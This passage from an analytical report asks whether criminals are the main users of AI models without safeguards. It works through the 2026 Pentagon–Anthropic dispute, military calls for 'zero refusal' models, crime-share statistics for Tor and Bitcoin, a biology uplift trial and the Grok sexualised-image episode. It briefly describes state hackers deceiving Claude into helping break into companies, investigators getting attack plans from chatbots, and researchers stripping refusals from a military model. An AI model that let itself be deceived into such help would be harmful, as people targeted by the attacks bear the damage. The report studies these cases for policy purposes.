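On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable", but that the department's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The court pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

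Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department relied on two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, but added that the department may choose any supplier it likes. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,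 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20 Morse predicted that the court would agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The military began replacing Claude without waiting for the judges to rule. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by early September the military had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other models, including ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

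The department therefore gave up a model because it came with two limits, even though Hegseth had called its capabilities "exquisite". This was the opposite of paying a premium for safety. It isn't clear how much capability the department lost. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent and other reporters that users of one major system liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude, but he had led the negotiations and was unlikely to say otherwise. The department may also have had other motives. Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance".

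### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The table compares Anthropic's terms, as the California court describes them, with OpenAI's, as the company describes them in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

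| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | AI may not direct weapons independently where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Where the model runs | On systems the company can't see into or change | Only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field |
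| Monitoring and filters | Limited monitoring that can't block anything and whose results the company can't see | Filters that OpenAI runs and can update |

OpenAI's weapons clause adds little to what existing department policy requires. The department can rewrite that policy, although OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force when it was signed. If OpenAI's account is right, the company has far more technical control than Anthropic had, because Anthropic's limits were only written promises that the department could probably have broken without the company noticing.

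The department rejected two written limits that it could easily have ignored, but accepted a supplier that runs its own filters. It seems to have objected mainly to a company deciding what the military may do, and less to safeguards themselves. That objection is serious. Even Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who worries about military models with few safeguards, thinks private companies should not make wartime decisions that belong to states.

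Several former officials doubt that OpenAI's limits will hold. In March, The Intercept (2026) quoted Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, who did not believe that the contract excludes intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Another former official said that the word "intentional" made it easy for the department to avoid the clause on surveillance.

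### Fewer conditions or fewer refusals

The demand for "all lawful uses" is about a contract. If Anthropic had agreed to it, Claude would not have changed and would still have refused whatever its training had taught it to refuse. The department also seems to have made a separate request for a model that refuses less.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that journalists obtained a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that defines its military models as ones that "have minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. But even on OpenAI's account,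 the Pentagon asked for such a model. The text doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove, so it's unclear how far the request went.

Governments have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court's record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

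Some developers of military models want to go much further. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue for "zero refusals" in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, saying that today's models refuse many legitimate questions about violence, terrorism and military technology from soldiers who may be in danger and short of time. When they altered a military model to stop it refusing, the share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its performance on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent.

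*ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how well models know the rules that govern armed forces, found far fewer refusals. One model refused 1.7 per cent of the questions, and Claude 4.5 Haiku refused 1.1 per cent. The two studies probably disagree because FitzGerald and colleagues set out to measure refusals, so they presumably chose questions that provoke them. But the few refusals in *ARMOR 2025* tended to concern serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and how they must treat detainees. A soldier who asks about these is trying to obey the law, and a refusal could make a violation more likely.

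The paper by FitzGerald and colleagues is direct evidence, at least in one field, against the claim that only criminals and unregulated actors want a model that refuses nothing. They would probably defend such a model by saying that an army doesn't expect its rifles to refuse either, and that training, orders and military courts still control a soldier who uses a model without safeguards. This is a good argument when a soldier asks how a weapon works, but it is weaker when a model does the work of hundreds of analysts. Each of those analysts could have refused an illegal order, and a commander who replaces them with a model no longer needs their consent.

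American law binds the Pentagon, and two courts spent much of 2026 deciding whether it had broken that law. A supporter of the claim could still call the Pentagon an unregulated actor, since it tried to escape its contractual limits and writes much of its own policy. But if "unregulated" covers the armed forces of a state with working courts, it covers almost every powerful actor.

### Fear of a model that disobeys

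Nobody in the dispute wanted a misaligned model, and the government's case against Anthropic rested on the fear of one. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the military would depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases, and that the company might alter Claude's behaviour during a war. The appeals court's majority found that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it doing authorised work. Two judges had suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

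Judge Lin found almost no evidence for this fear. Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has it, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

If so, switching to ChatGPT and Grok did not reduce the general risk. The department had good reason to worry about unreliable models, because testing can miss a great deal, as it did with Claude Mythos 5, but that reason applied equally to the suppliers it kept.

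### Armies that build on open-weight models

An army can avoid a supplier's limits by downloading an open-weight model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT, which they had described in a paper that June. The tool used an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Llama's licence forbade military use, and Meta called this use unauthorised but had no way to stop it. Within days of the report, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

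Chinese forces have since turned to Chinese models. Reuters examined procurement notices in 2025 and found a dozen from the Chinese military that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned a model from Alibaba. In February of that year, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle, supposedly run by DeepSeek's model, that could carry out combat support on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. The notices show only what the military hopes to buy, and Norinco was promoting a product it hopes to sell, so neither proves that soldiers rely on these systems.

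American developers do the same. The model that FitzGerald and colleagues altered was an open-weight one they had first trained for military work. There seems to be very little public evidence about insurgents and other armed groups, apart from unverified boasts such as the one in the pro-ISIS chat room.

These cases show demand for models that nobody else controls. None of the Chinese documents that Reuters described contains a request for a model without refusals, though an army that retrains a model on military material may unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards. Control matters more to a foreign army than to most users because the supplier's government may cut it off, as the US government cut off users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

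A state with its own AI companies can also commission a model to its own specifications, and outsiders would probably never hear of it. Public evidence about states therefore has the same gap as evidence about skilled criminals, though states have more money and stricter secrecy.

### State-linked hackers

Hackers who work for governments are a better test than soldiers of whether states use unaligned models. Their attacks are illegal in the countries they target, mainstream models should refuse to help, and the hackers could afford to run large open-weight models privately. Yet AI companies keep finding them using mainstream services.

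In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models mostly for research, translation and simple coding. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-backed group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases. According to *Google*, an MSSP Alert article on threats from AI, AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only four to six points in each attack. The attackers had got Claude to help by falsely presenting the work as legitimate. They also had to check its results, because Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work.

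Google also described malicious software that month that queries an AI model while running and changes its behaviour based on the responses. Russian military hackers used one such program against Ukraine. It queried a standard open-weight model from Alibaba on a public platform, requesting only routine commands that the model had no obvious reason to refuse.

By May 2026, groups linked to China and North Korea were showing strong interest in using AI to find and exploit software flaws, and some had specialised collections of data on such flaws, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. SecurityWeek reports that one Chinese group was experimenting with AI coding tools to automate its attacks from the first break-in onwards. A group that builds its own tools this way can switch models as soon as a company bans it.

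Claude, ChatGPT and Alibaba's model all had safeguards, but the hackers either got past them or didn't need to. Like ordinary criminals, they apparently cared more about the quality and convenience of mainstream models than about the fewer restrictions of an altered one. But other state-linked groups may also be running open-weight models privately, as the one mentioned earlier does, and an intelligence agency with its own computing centre would be the hardest to detect.

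### Reliability against rivalry

The argument that states will pay for safer models starts from self-interest. A weapon that misidentifies its target can kill the soldiers beside it or start a war that nobody intended, and its owner bears much of that harm. Armies already spend heavily on testing for this reason. OpenAI's contract cites a department directive that requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass rigorous tests in realistic conditions before deployment. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so both countries accepted a limit on their use of AI while competing fiercely over the technology.

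The opposing argument is that an army weighs the risk of an accident against the risk of losing to an enemy. Suppose that fielding a new system without six months of testing adds a one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion accident, an expected loss of $200 million. If losing a war would cost $1 trillion, the tests are worth doing only if the delay raises the chance of losing by less than 0.02 percentage points. Commanders can't estimate such a small change in probability, so their decision will depend largely on how threatened they feel. If the enemy responds by skipping its own tests, both armies run the extra risk of accidents and neither gains a lead, as in the racing models described earlier.

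American policy in 2026 leans towards speed. The strategy memo that Hegseth issued on January 9 aims for military "AI dominance" (Department of War (2026)) and asks the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It also requires every new AI contract to allow "any lawful use", which hardened the dispute with Anthropic. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI down, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The directive on testing weapons is department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive parts of it.

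The memo about speed shows that the department's leaders see testing as a burden to minimise, but it doesn't prove that officers will field weapons they distrust. The department still tested each version of Claude before using it. One official also told Vincent that the tools on its general AI platform lagged far behind what he could do at home, partly because he couldn't build agents on the platform, which suggests that the organisation is cautious.

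The argument from self-interest also covers only one of Anthropic's two limits, the one on weapons. A general has reason to insist on a reliable weapon even if no supplier asks him to. But when a mass surveillance model wrongly flags a law-abiding citizen, the citizen suffers and the agency may never find out. If the model works perfectly, the harm to privacy may be greater. Better alignment with the agency's wishes would not reduce that harm, and competition with China gives the agency no reason to care about it. Only courts, legislators or a supplier's refusal can make the agency care, and in 2026 the department replaced the supplier that refused.

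## Could a small criminal minority cause most of the harm?

Criminals could cause most of the harm even if they are a small minority of the people who use unaligned models. If 1 per cent of users are criminals and each does 100 times as much harm as any other user, then for every 100 units of harm that criminals cause, all other users together cause 99. Criminals would therefore cause just over half of the harm.

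More generally, if a fraction s of users are criminals and each does k times as much harm as any other user, the criminals' share of the harm is

sk / (sk + 1 − s)

| Criminal share of users | Each does 10 times the harm | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Nobody has measured k, but it is probably large. A fraudster might steal $50,000 in a year, while a person who writes stories with an altered model might do no measurable harm. If the average non-criminal user does $1 of damage a year, k is 50,000, and criminals who make up one user in 10,000 cause 83 per cent of the harm.

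Criminals could cause a large share of the harm without being the main users in any other sense, just as a few callers cause nearly all telephone fraud. Their share also doesn't measure the total harm. Criminals could cause half the damage from a model whether the total was $2 million a year or $2 billion, but only the $2 billion model would be an obvious candidate for a ban.

### Tor and Bitcoin

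Researchers have measured the criminal share for two older technologies that also attract both offenders and people with lawful reasons to avoid control. One is Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website by routing traffic through several volunteers' computers. It also hosts hidden services, which are sites reachable only through Tor.

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020) used data from the computers through which people enter the network. They estimated that about 6.7 per cent of users connect to hidden services on an average day in an average country. These users would cause most of the harm if each caused more than 14 times as much as the average other user.

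Jardine and colleagues treat a connection to a hidden service as a sign of probable malicious use, because a disproportionate number of these services are illicit. But some news organisations run hidden services, and a thief can use Tor to break into an ordinary website without connecting to a hidden service. So the true criminal share could be higher or lower than 6.7 per cent.

The share was about 7.8 per cent in countries rated "free" and 4.8 per cent in those rated "not free". People living under censorship presumably have more harmless reasons to use Tor, which lowers the share even if the number of offenders stays the same. The criminal share of an unaligned model's users likewise depends on how many other people have a reason to want it.

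Counting sites gives a higher figure than counting users. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey in which 206 of 1,171 hidden services, or 17.6 per cent, shared child abuse material. That share, for one type of crime, is more than twice the share of users that Jardine and colleagues found for all malicious purposes.

For Bitcoin, a digital currency that people can use without a bank, the estimates are much further apart. In *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019) started with Bitcoin addresses that were almost certainly involved in crime, including some posted on forums about drug and weapons deals. They then used statistical models and the network of payments to estimate who else was involved. They concluded that about a quarter of users took part in illegal activity, which accounted for 46 per cent of transactions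 and about $76 billion a year.

ETF Stream, a financial news site, citing the same research, reported that illegal activity accounted for about a fifth of the dollar value of transactions and half of all bitcoin holdings. If these figures are right, the average illegal user made about 2.6 times as many transactions as the average lawful user, but those transactions were on average less than a third as large.

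In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, Makarov and Schoar (2021) linked as many addresses as they could to real organisations. They found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3 per cent of Bitcoin volume. In later slides, they put illegal transactions at $2.4 billion in 2020.

| Technology | What researchers counted | Share linked to crime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
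| Tor | Users on an average day | 6.7% | Jardine and colleagues |
| Tor | Hidden services, child abuse material only | 17.6% | 2013 survey |
| Bitcoin | Users | About 25% | Foley and colleagues |
| Bitcoin | Transactions | 46% | Foley and colleagues |
| Bitcoin | Dollar value of transactions | About 20% | ETF Stream, on the same research |
| Bitcoin | Holdings | About 50% | ETF Stream, on the same research |
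| Bitcoin | Volume, with gambling counted as crime | Under 3% | Makarov and Schoar |

Part of the difference may be real. Foley and colleagues found that the illegal share falls as mainstream interest in Bitcoin grows, and Makarov and Schoar studied a later period. But new lawful users don't reduce the amount of illegal activity, and the later estimate of that amount is also about 30 times smaller. Some offenders may have moved to currencies that are harder to trace. The rest of the difference probably comes from the methods. Counting only identifiable offenders misses the others, while extrapolating from known offenders may include innocent people who traded with them.

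Crime's share of Bitcoin use also depends on the total it is measured against. According to Makarov and Schoar, exchanges and similar businesses, where people mostly trade Bitcoin as an investment, have accounted for 75 per cent of its real volume since 2015. A few large investors can therefore make crime a small share of volume, even if many of the people who buy things with Bitcoin are buying drugs.

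Estimates for AI have varied in a similar way. One team found that 6 per cent of applications built on uncensored models were malicious, and another found 25 per cent. The AI estimates are also harder to improve. Later researchers could check the first Bitcoin estimate because every payment appears in a public record, but running a model on a private machine leaves no such record.

Another difference is that Tor's lawful users help hide its criminal ones, because a person is harder to pick out in a larger crowd. A criminal running an altered model on his own computer gains no such protection from lawful users of the same model. If every lawful user gave up altered models, criminals could keep using the copies they already have, though fewer people might publish new ones.

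### What offenders could have done anyway

The marginal risk of unaligned models is the harm that happens with them minus the harm that would happen if offenders had only search engines, mainstream models and their own skill. If a criminal could have sent the same scam emails with a mainstream model, taking away his unaligned one would have protected nobody, so the harm from those emails isn't part of the marginal risk.

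In the first example, the criminal in each group of 100 users caused 100 units of harm. If he could have caused 90 of those units without the unaligned model, the model added only 10. If the other 99 users could not have caused any of their 99 units without it, the criminal's share falls from about half of all the harm to 10 of the 109 units the model added, or 9 per cent.

Much of the evidence suggests that offenders do have good substitutes for unaligned models. As described earlier, forum users and the criminals caught by AI companies have relied mostly on mainstream models. Even for terrorism, the safeguards on these models are a weak barrier. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office obtained attack plans from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini.

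Marginal risk is largest where a mainstream model would refuse and no good substitute exists, as with sexual images of children. The marginal risk of unaligned models also rises when AI companies make their own safeguards more effective, even if the unaligned models don't change.

Marginal risk can also mislead when people estimate it for one model at a time. If ten altered models are equally good at writing malware, each publisher can truthfully say that removing its model would prevent no crime, because nine others would remain. But removing all ten might prevent a lot of crime. A government deciding whether to restrict unaligned models should therefore estimate the marginal risk of the whole group.

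### A trial with 153 novices

For biological weapons, the main question is whether AI helps people do something they could not have done with a search engine. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt five tasks based on the work of producing a virus. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease.

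Seventy-six people were randomly assigned to a group that could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Staff gave neither group technical help, and the judges didn't know which group had produced the results.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3 per cent), but chance could explain that difference. AI users also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

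Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely.

The models often gave wrong answers to technical questions, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to see AI as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

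The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so they didn't have to obtain materials in secret or carry out a whole project. But they were novices, and someone with scientific training would be better at spotting a model's mistakes.

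The trial tested mid-2025 models, and the best open-weight models of late 2026 are more capable in general. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also compared AI with a search engine, not an unaligned model with a mainstream one. A mainstream model will answer many ordinary laboratory questions, so an offender could get some of any benefit from AI without an unaligned model.

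Even a small increase in an attacker's chance of success matters if success would be catastrophic. If 200 people a year seriously tried to make a biological weapon, each had a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding with a search engine, and each success killed 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 2,000 deaths a year. AI would add 800 expected deaths a year if it multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, and 3,240 if it multiplied it by 2.62. These figures are invented, and an attack involves more than laboratory work, but they show why a range as wide as the one in the trial isn't very reassuring.

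### The first major attack

Such an attack would also invalidate any estimate based on past harm. Suppose 10,000 criminals use unaligned models, and 9,999 of them do $10,000 of damage each, or about $100 million together. If the last one does $1 billion of damage, he causes 91 per cent of the total. A researcher who studied only the other 9,999 would have a good picture of the typical offender but would miss most of the harm.

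In October 2026, four researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong.

One of the four, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, explained their thinking in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, thresholds they took from laws on frontier AI. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

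That forecast supports the worry about open-weight models, but it rules out only closed models with good safeguards. The attackers could use an unaltered open-weight model, or a popular chatbot whose safeguards turn out to be weak, so they would not need a model whose safeguards someone had removed.

Some terrorism researchers expect less dramatic effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicts that extremists will exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Small altered models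 are cheap but not very reliable.

But armed groups are already using AI. Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, and they said they had begun using it years ago. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer paper, finds that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations. Boko Haram is clearly an unregulated actor, but a group can do much of this with a mainstream model.

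The two views are compatible. Most terrorists may use AI for propaganda and routine planning, as the sceptics expect, but one group may still use it for an attack far worse than all the rest. The harm from that attack would be attributable to unaligned models only if a mainstream model would have refused to help and the attackers could not have carried it out without AI.

### When ordinary users become offenders

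The arithmetic so far is based on a fixed group of criminals who already intend to offend, so it leaves out people who commit an offence only because a model makes it easy. Users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, did this on a very large scale in the winter of 2025–26.

Grok had recently gained a feature that let people alter pictures by typing a request. A request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports that from late December, users flooded the chatbot's account with requests to undress real women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. At first, Musk joined in by reposting pictures of himself and others in bikinis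 (The Daily Aus, *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*).

Conger and colleagues estimated that Grok produced and publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. An AI classifier labelled 12,995 of them (65 per cent) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total, or roughly 190 a minute. The group estimated that about 23,000 of these showed children.

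The estimate of 3 million sexualized images includes pictures of people in swimwear, so it isn't a count of crimes. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group behind the estimate didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from invented ones. Laws on such images also differ between countries. But sexual images of children are illegal in many places, and even a small part of the total would mean a very large number of victims.

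These figures also don't show how many people were responsible. If the average user made 100 of the images, about 30,000 people were involved, and if the average was 10, about 300,000 were. Presumably few of them had visited a criminal forum. They were using a mainstream product, mostly in public, and many may have thought of the images as a joke.

This kind of offending can raise the criminal share of a model's users even if the model attracts no more criminals. In a hypothetical example, a model has 1,000 users, 10 of whom were already criminals. If 5 per cent of the other 990 use it once to make an abusive image, offenders rise from 1 per cent of users to about 6 per cent. If half of the 990 do, offenders become a majority. Supporters of the claim could then say that criminals are the main users, but most of those criminals would have become criminals by using the model.

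The episode also shows that marginal risk should be measured against what people would have done without the model, rather than what they could have done, which is the usual test. Most Grok users could have got these pictures another way, since a forum member was selling them for $1 each in 2023, but most probably wouldn't have bothered. The marginal harm was therefore large, even though the ability to make such pictures already existed.

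The same reasoning applies to the worry about isolated people whose chatbots praise their violent ideas, since they might never act without the encouragement.

Identity checks do little against people who have no criminal record and no plan to offend. On January 9, xAI limited Grok's editing of existing images to paying customers, who are easier to identify, but Engadget judged that this merely made the problem a paid feature. Five days later, X restricted how Grok could edit pictures of real people. Several countries also banned Grok because of the flood of images, AFP reports.

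Altered image models could already make such pictures, but users had to find a model, download it and get it running. That small amount of trouble apparently put off a great many people, and a website that runs an altered model for its visitors removes that trouble.

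## Can laws and hosting rules keep lawful users away from unaligned models?

Laws and hosting rules can make unaligned models harder to get. If a government banned altered models, or hosting platforms stopped offering them, many law-abiding users would presumably give them up. Supporters of the claim could then defend a conditional version, that once unaligned models are illegal or hard enough to get, most remaining users will be criminals.

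### Criminal by definition or by choice

Some of the remaining users would use the model for fraud, extortion or abuse, while others would be criminals only because the ban made it an offence to have the model.

The invented model discussed earlier has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are criminals, 50 object to all limits and 850 want one limit lifted. If a government makes it a crime to possess the model, and 600 of the 850 give it up while everyone else keeps using it, all 400 remaining users are offenders. The criminal share has risen from 10 to 100 per cent, but only 100 of the 400, or 25 per cent, use the model for anything that was a crime before. The other 300 want the same things they wanted before the ban, so their new legal status is no evidence about demand.

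The rise from 10 to 25 per cent is a real change in who uses the model, and it depends on which group gives up more easily. If a model has C criminal and L lawful users, and a restriction leaves a fraction a of the criminals and a fraction b of the others, the share who are criminals by choice is

aC / (aC + bL)

If the restriction drives away criminals and other users at the same rate, the criminals' share of users doesn't change. The example has 100 criminals and 900 other users. If every criminal stays, criminals become a majority only when fewer than one in nine of the others remain. If half the criminals leave, that threshold falls to one in 18.

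The criminal share is therefore a poor measure of whether a restriction works. If a rule drove away 90 of the 100 criminals and half of the other users, the criminal share would fall to about 2 per cent. The claim would then be further from the truth, even though the rule had removed most of the criminals.

Nobody has measured how readily different users would give up altered models in response to laws and hosting rules. Companies would probably stop using them first, because they have legal advice and reputations to protect, but few companies seem to use them now. Many fraudsters might stop too, because a mainstream model does most of what they need. People who make sexual images of children would be among the last to stop, along with people who object to safeguards on principle.

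### Rules for those who build and alter models

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how they trained their models, among other duties. Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become a provider. Under European Commission guidelines, this applies particularly when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement of the act on them.

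Removing safeguards takes far less computing power than that. Even O'Brien and colleagues, who simulated an attack to restore missing knowledge and not just remove refusals, used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Someone who strips out a model's refusals on a laptop in a few minutes therefore almost certainly doesn't become a provider. The duties stay with the original developer, who has no control over the altered copies.

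The act also applies only to models supplied "in the course of commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains. It might cover a company that gives away an altered model to attract customers, but probably not a hobbyist who publishes one for fun. A person who only downloads a model supplies nothing. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide from another law firm, Freshfields, adds that providers of some open-source models may be exempt from key duties if the model poses no systemic risk.

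California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulate developers. The main duties, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, apply to companies that train the very largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that publish capable open-weight models are exempt from most of these duties, as is almost everyone who modifies such a model. Neither law prohibits developers from publishing weights, requires safeguards that survive modification, or restricts which models people may run.

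### Bans on abusive images

Laws against abusive images prohibit particular outputs but don't prohibit models that lack refusals. The AI Act's ban on "nudifiers", systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The EU added it through amendments that came into force in July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

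A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such images. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it also breaks the law if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification. The ban could therefore cover a mainstream product that behaved as Grok did last winter, even though nobody had removed its safeguards. It might not cover a general image model that produces such images only after a user retrains it.

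The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million, while a one-person business with a turnover of €200,000 could owe at most €14,000. The small business might treat that as a cost of doing business if the police rarely caught anyone.

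Publishing the system as open source is no defence, because the act's exclusion for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The firm was writing about the original prohibitions, but the new ones are in the same article of the act.

The ban also applies to deployers, meaning those who use an AI system, but only if they use it to make the forbidden material. The act doesn't count anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose as a deployer. So a man who makes a fake nude picture of a neighbour on his own computer probably doesn't break the AI Act, though he may well break his country's criminal law. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, takes a more direct approach by making it an offence to possess, create or distribute an AI tool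 designed to make sexual images of children.

Even a possession ban creates little of the relabelling problem when it is this narrow, because hardly anyone has a lawful use for such a tool. But a ban on every model with safeguards removed would treat novelists and extremism researchers the same as fraudsters, although only the fraudsters intend to harm anyone.

### Liability for companies that use the models

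Governments and courts can also discourage the use of unaligned models without banning them, by making companies pay for the harm their AI does. In the earlier example, a firm that bore a tenth of the $100,000 of expected harm saved money by using the unaligned model. If the law made it bear a quarter, its expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $25,000, which is more than the extra $20,000 that the safer model costs. The firm would then choose the safer model to save money, without any change in its legal status.

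Liability works best against a company that has assets and customers who know whom to sue. A victim can in principle also sue a careless person at home, but must identify that person first.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a person running a downloaded model at home? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developers, and people who modify a model very heavily | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Mainly large companies that train the biggest models | No |
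| EU ban on "nudifiers" and abuse-image systems | Those who supply such systems, and those who use them professionally to make the images | Probably not, if the use is purely personal |
| British bill on abuse-image tools | Anyone who possesses, creates or distributes one | Yes |
| Liability for harm | Whoever is legally responsible for the harm | In principle, if the victim can identify the person |

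### Hosting platforms as the gate

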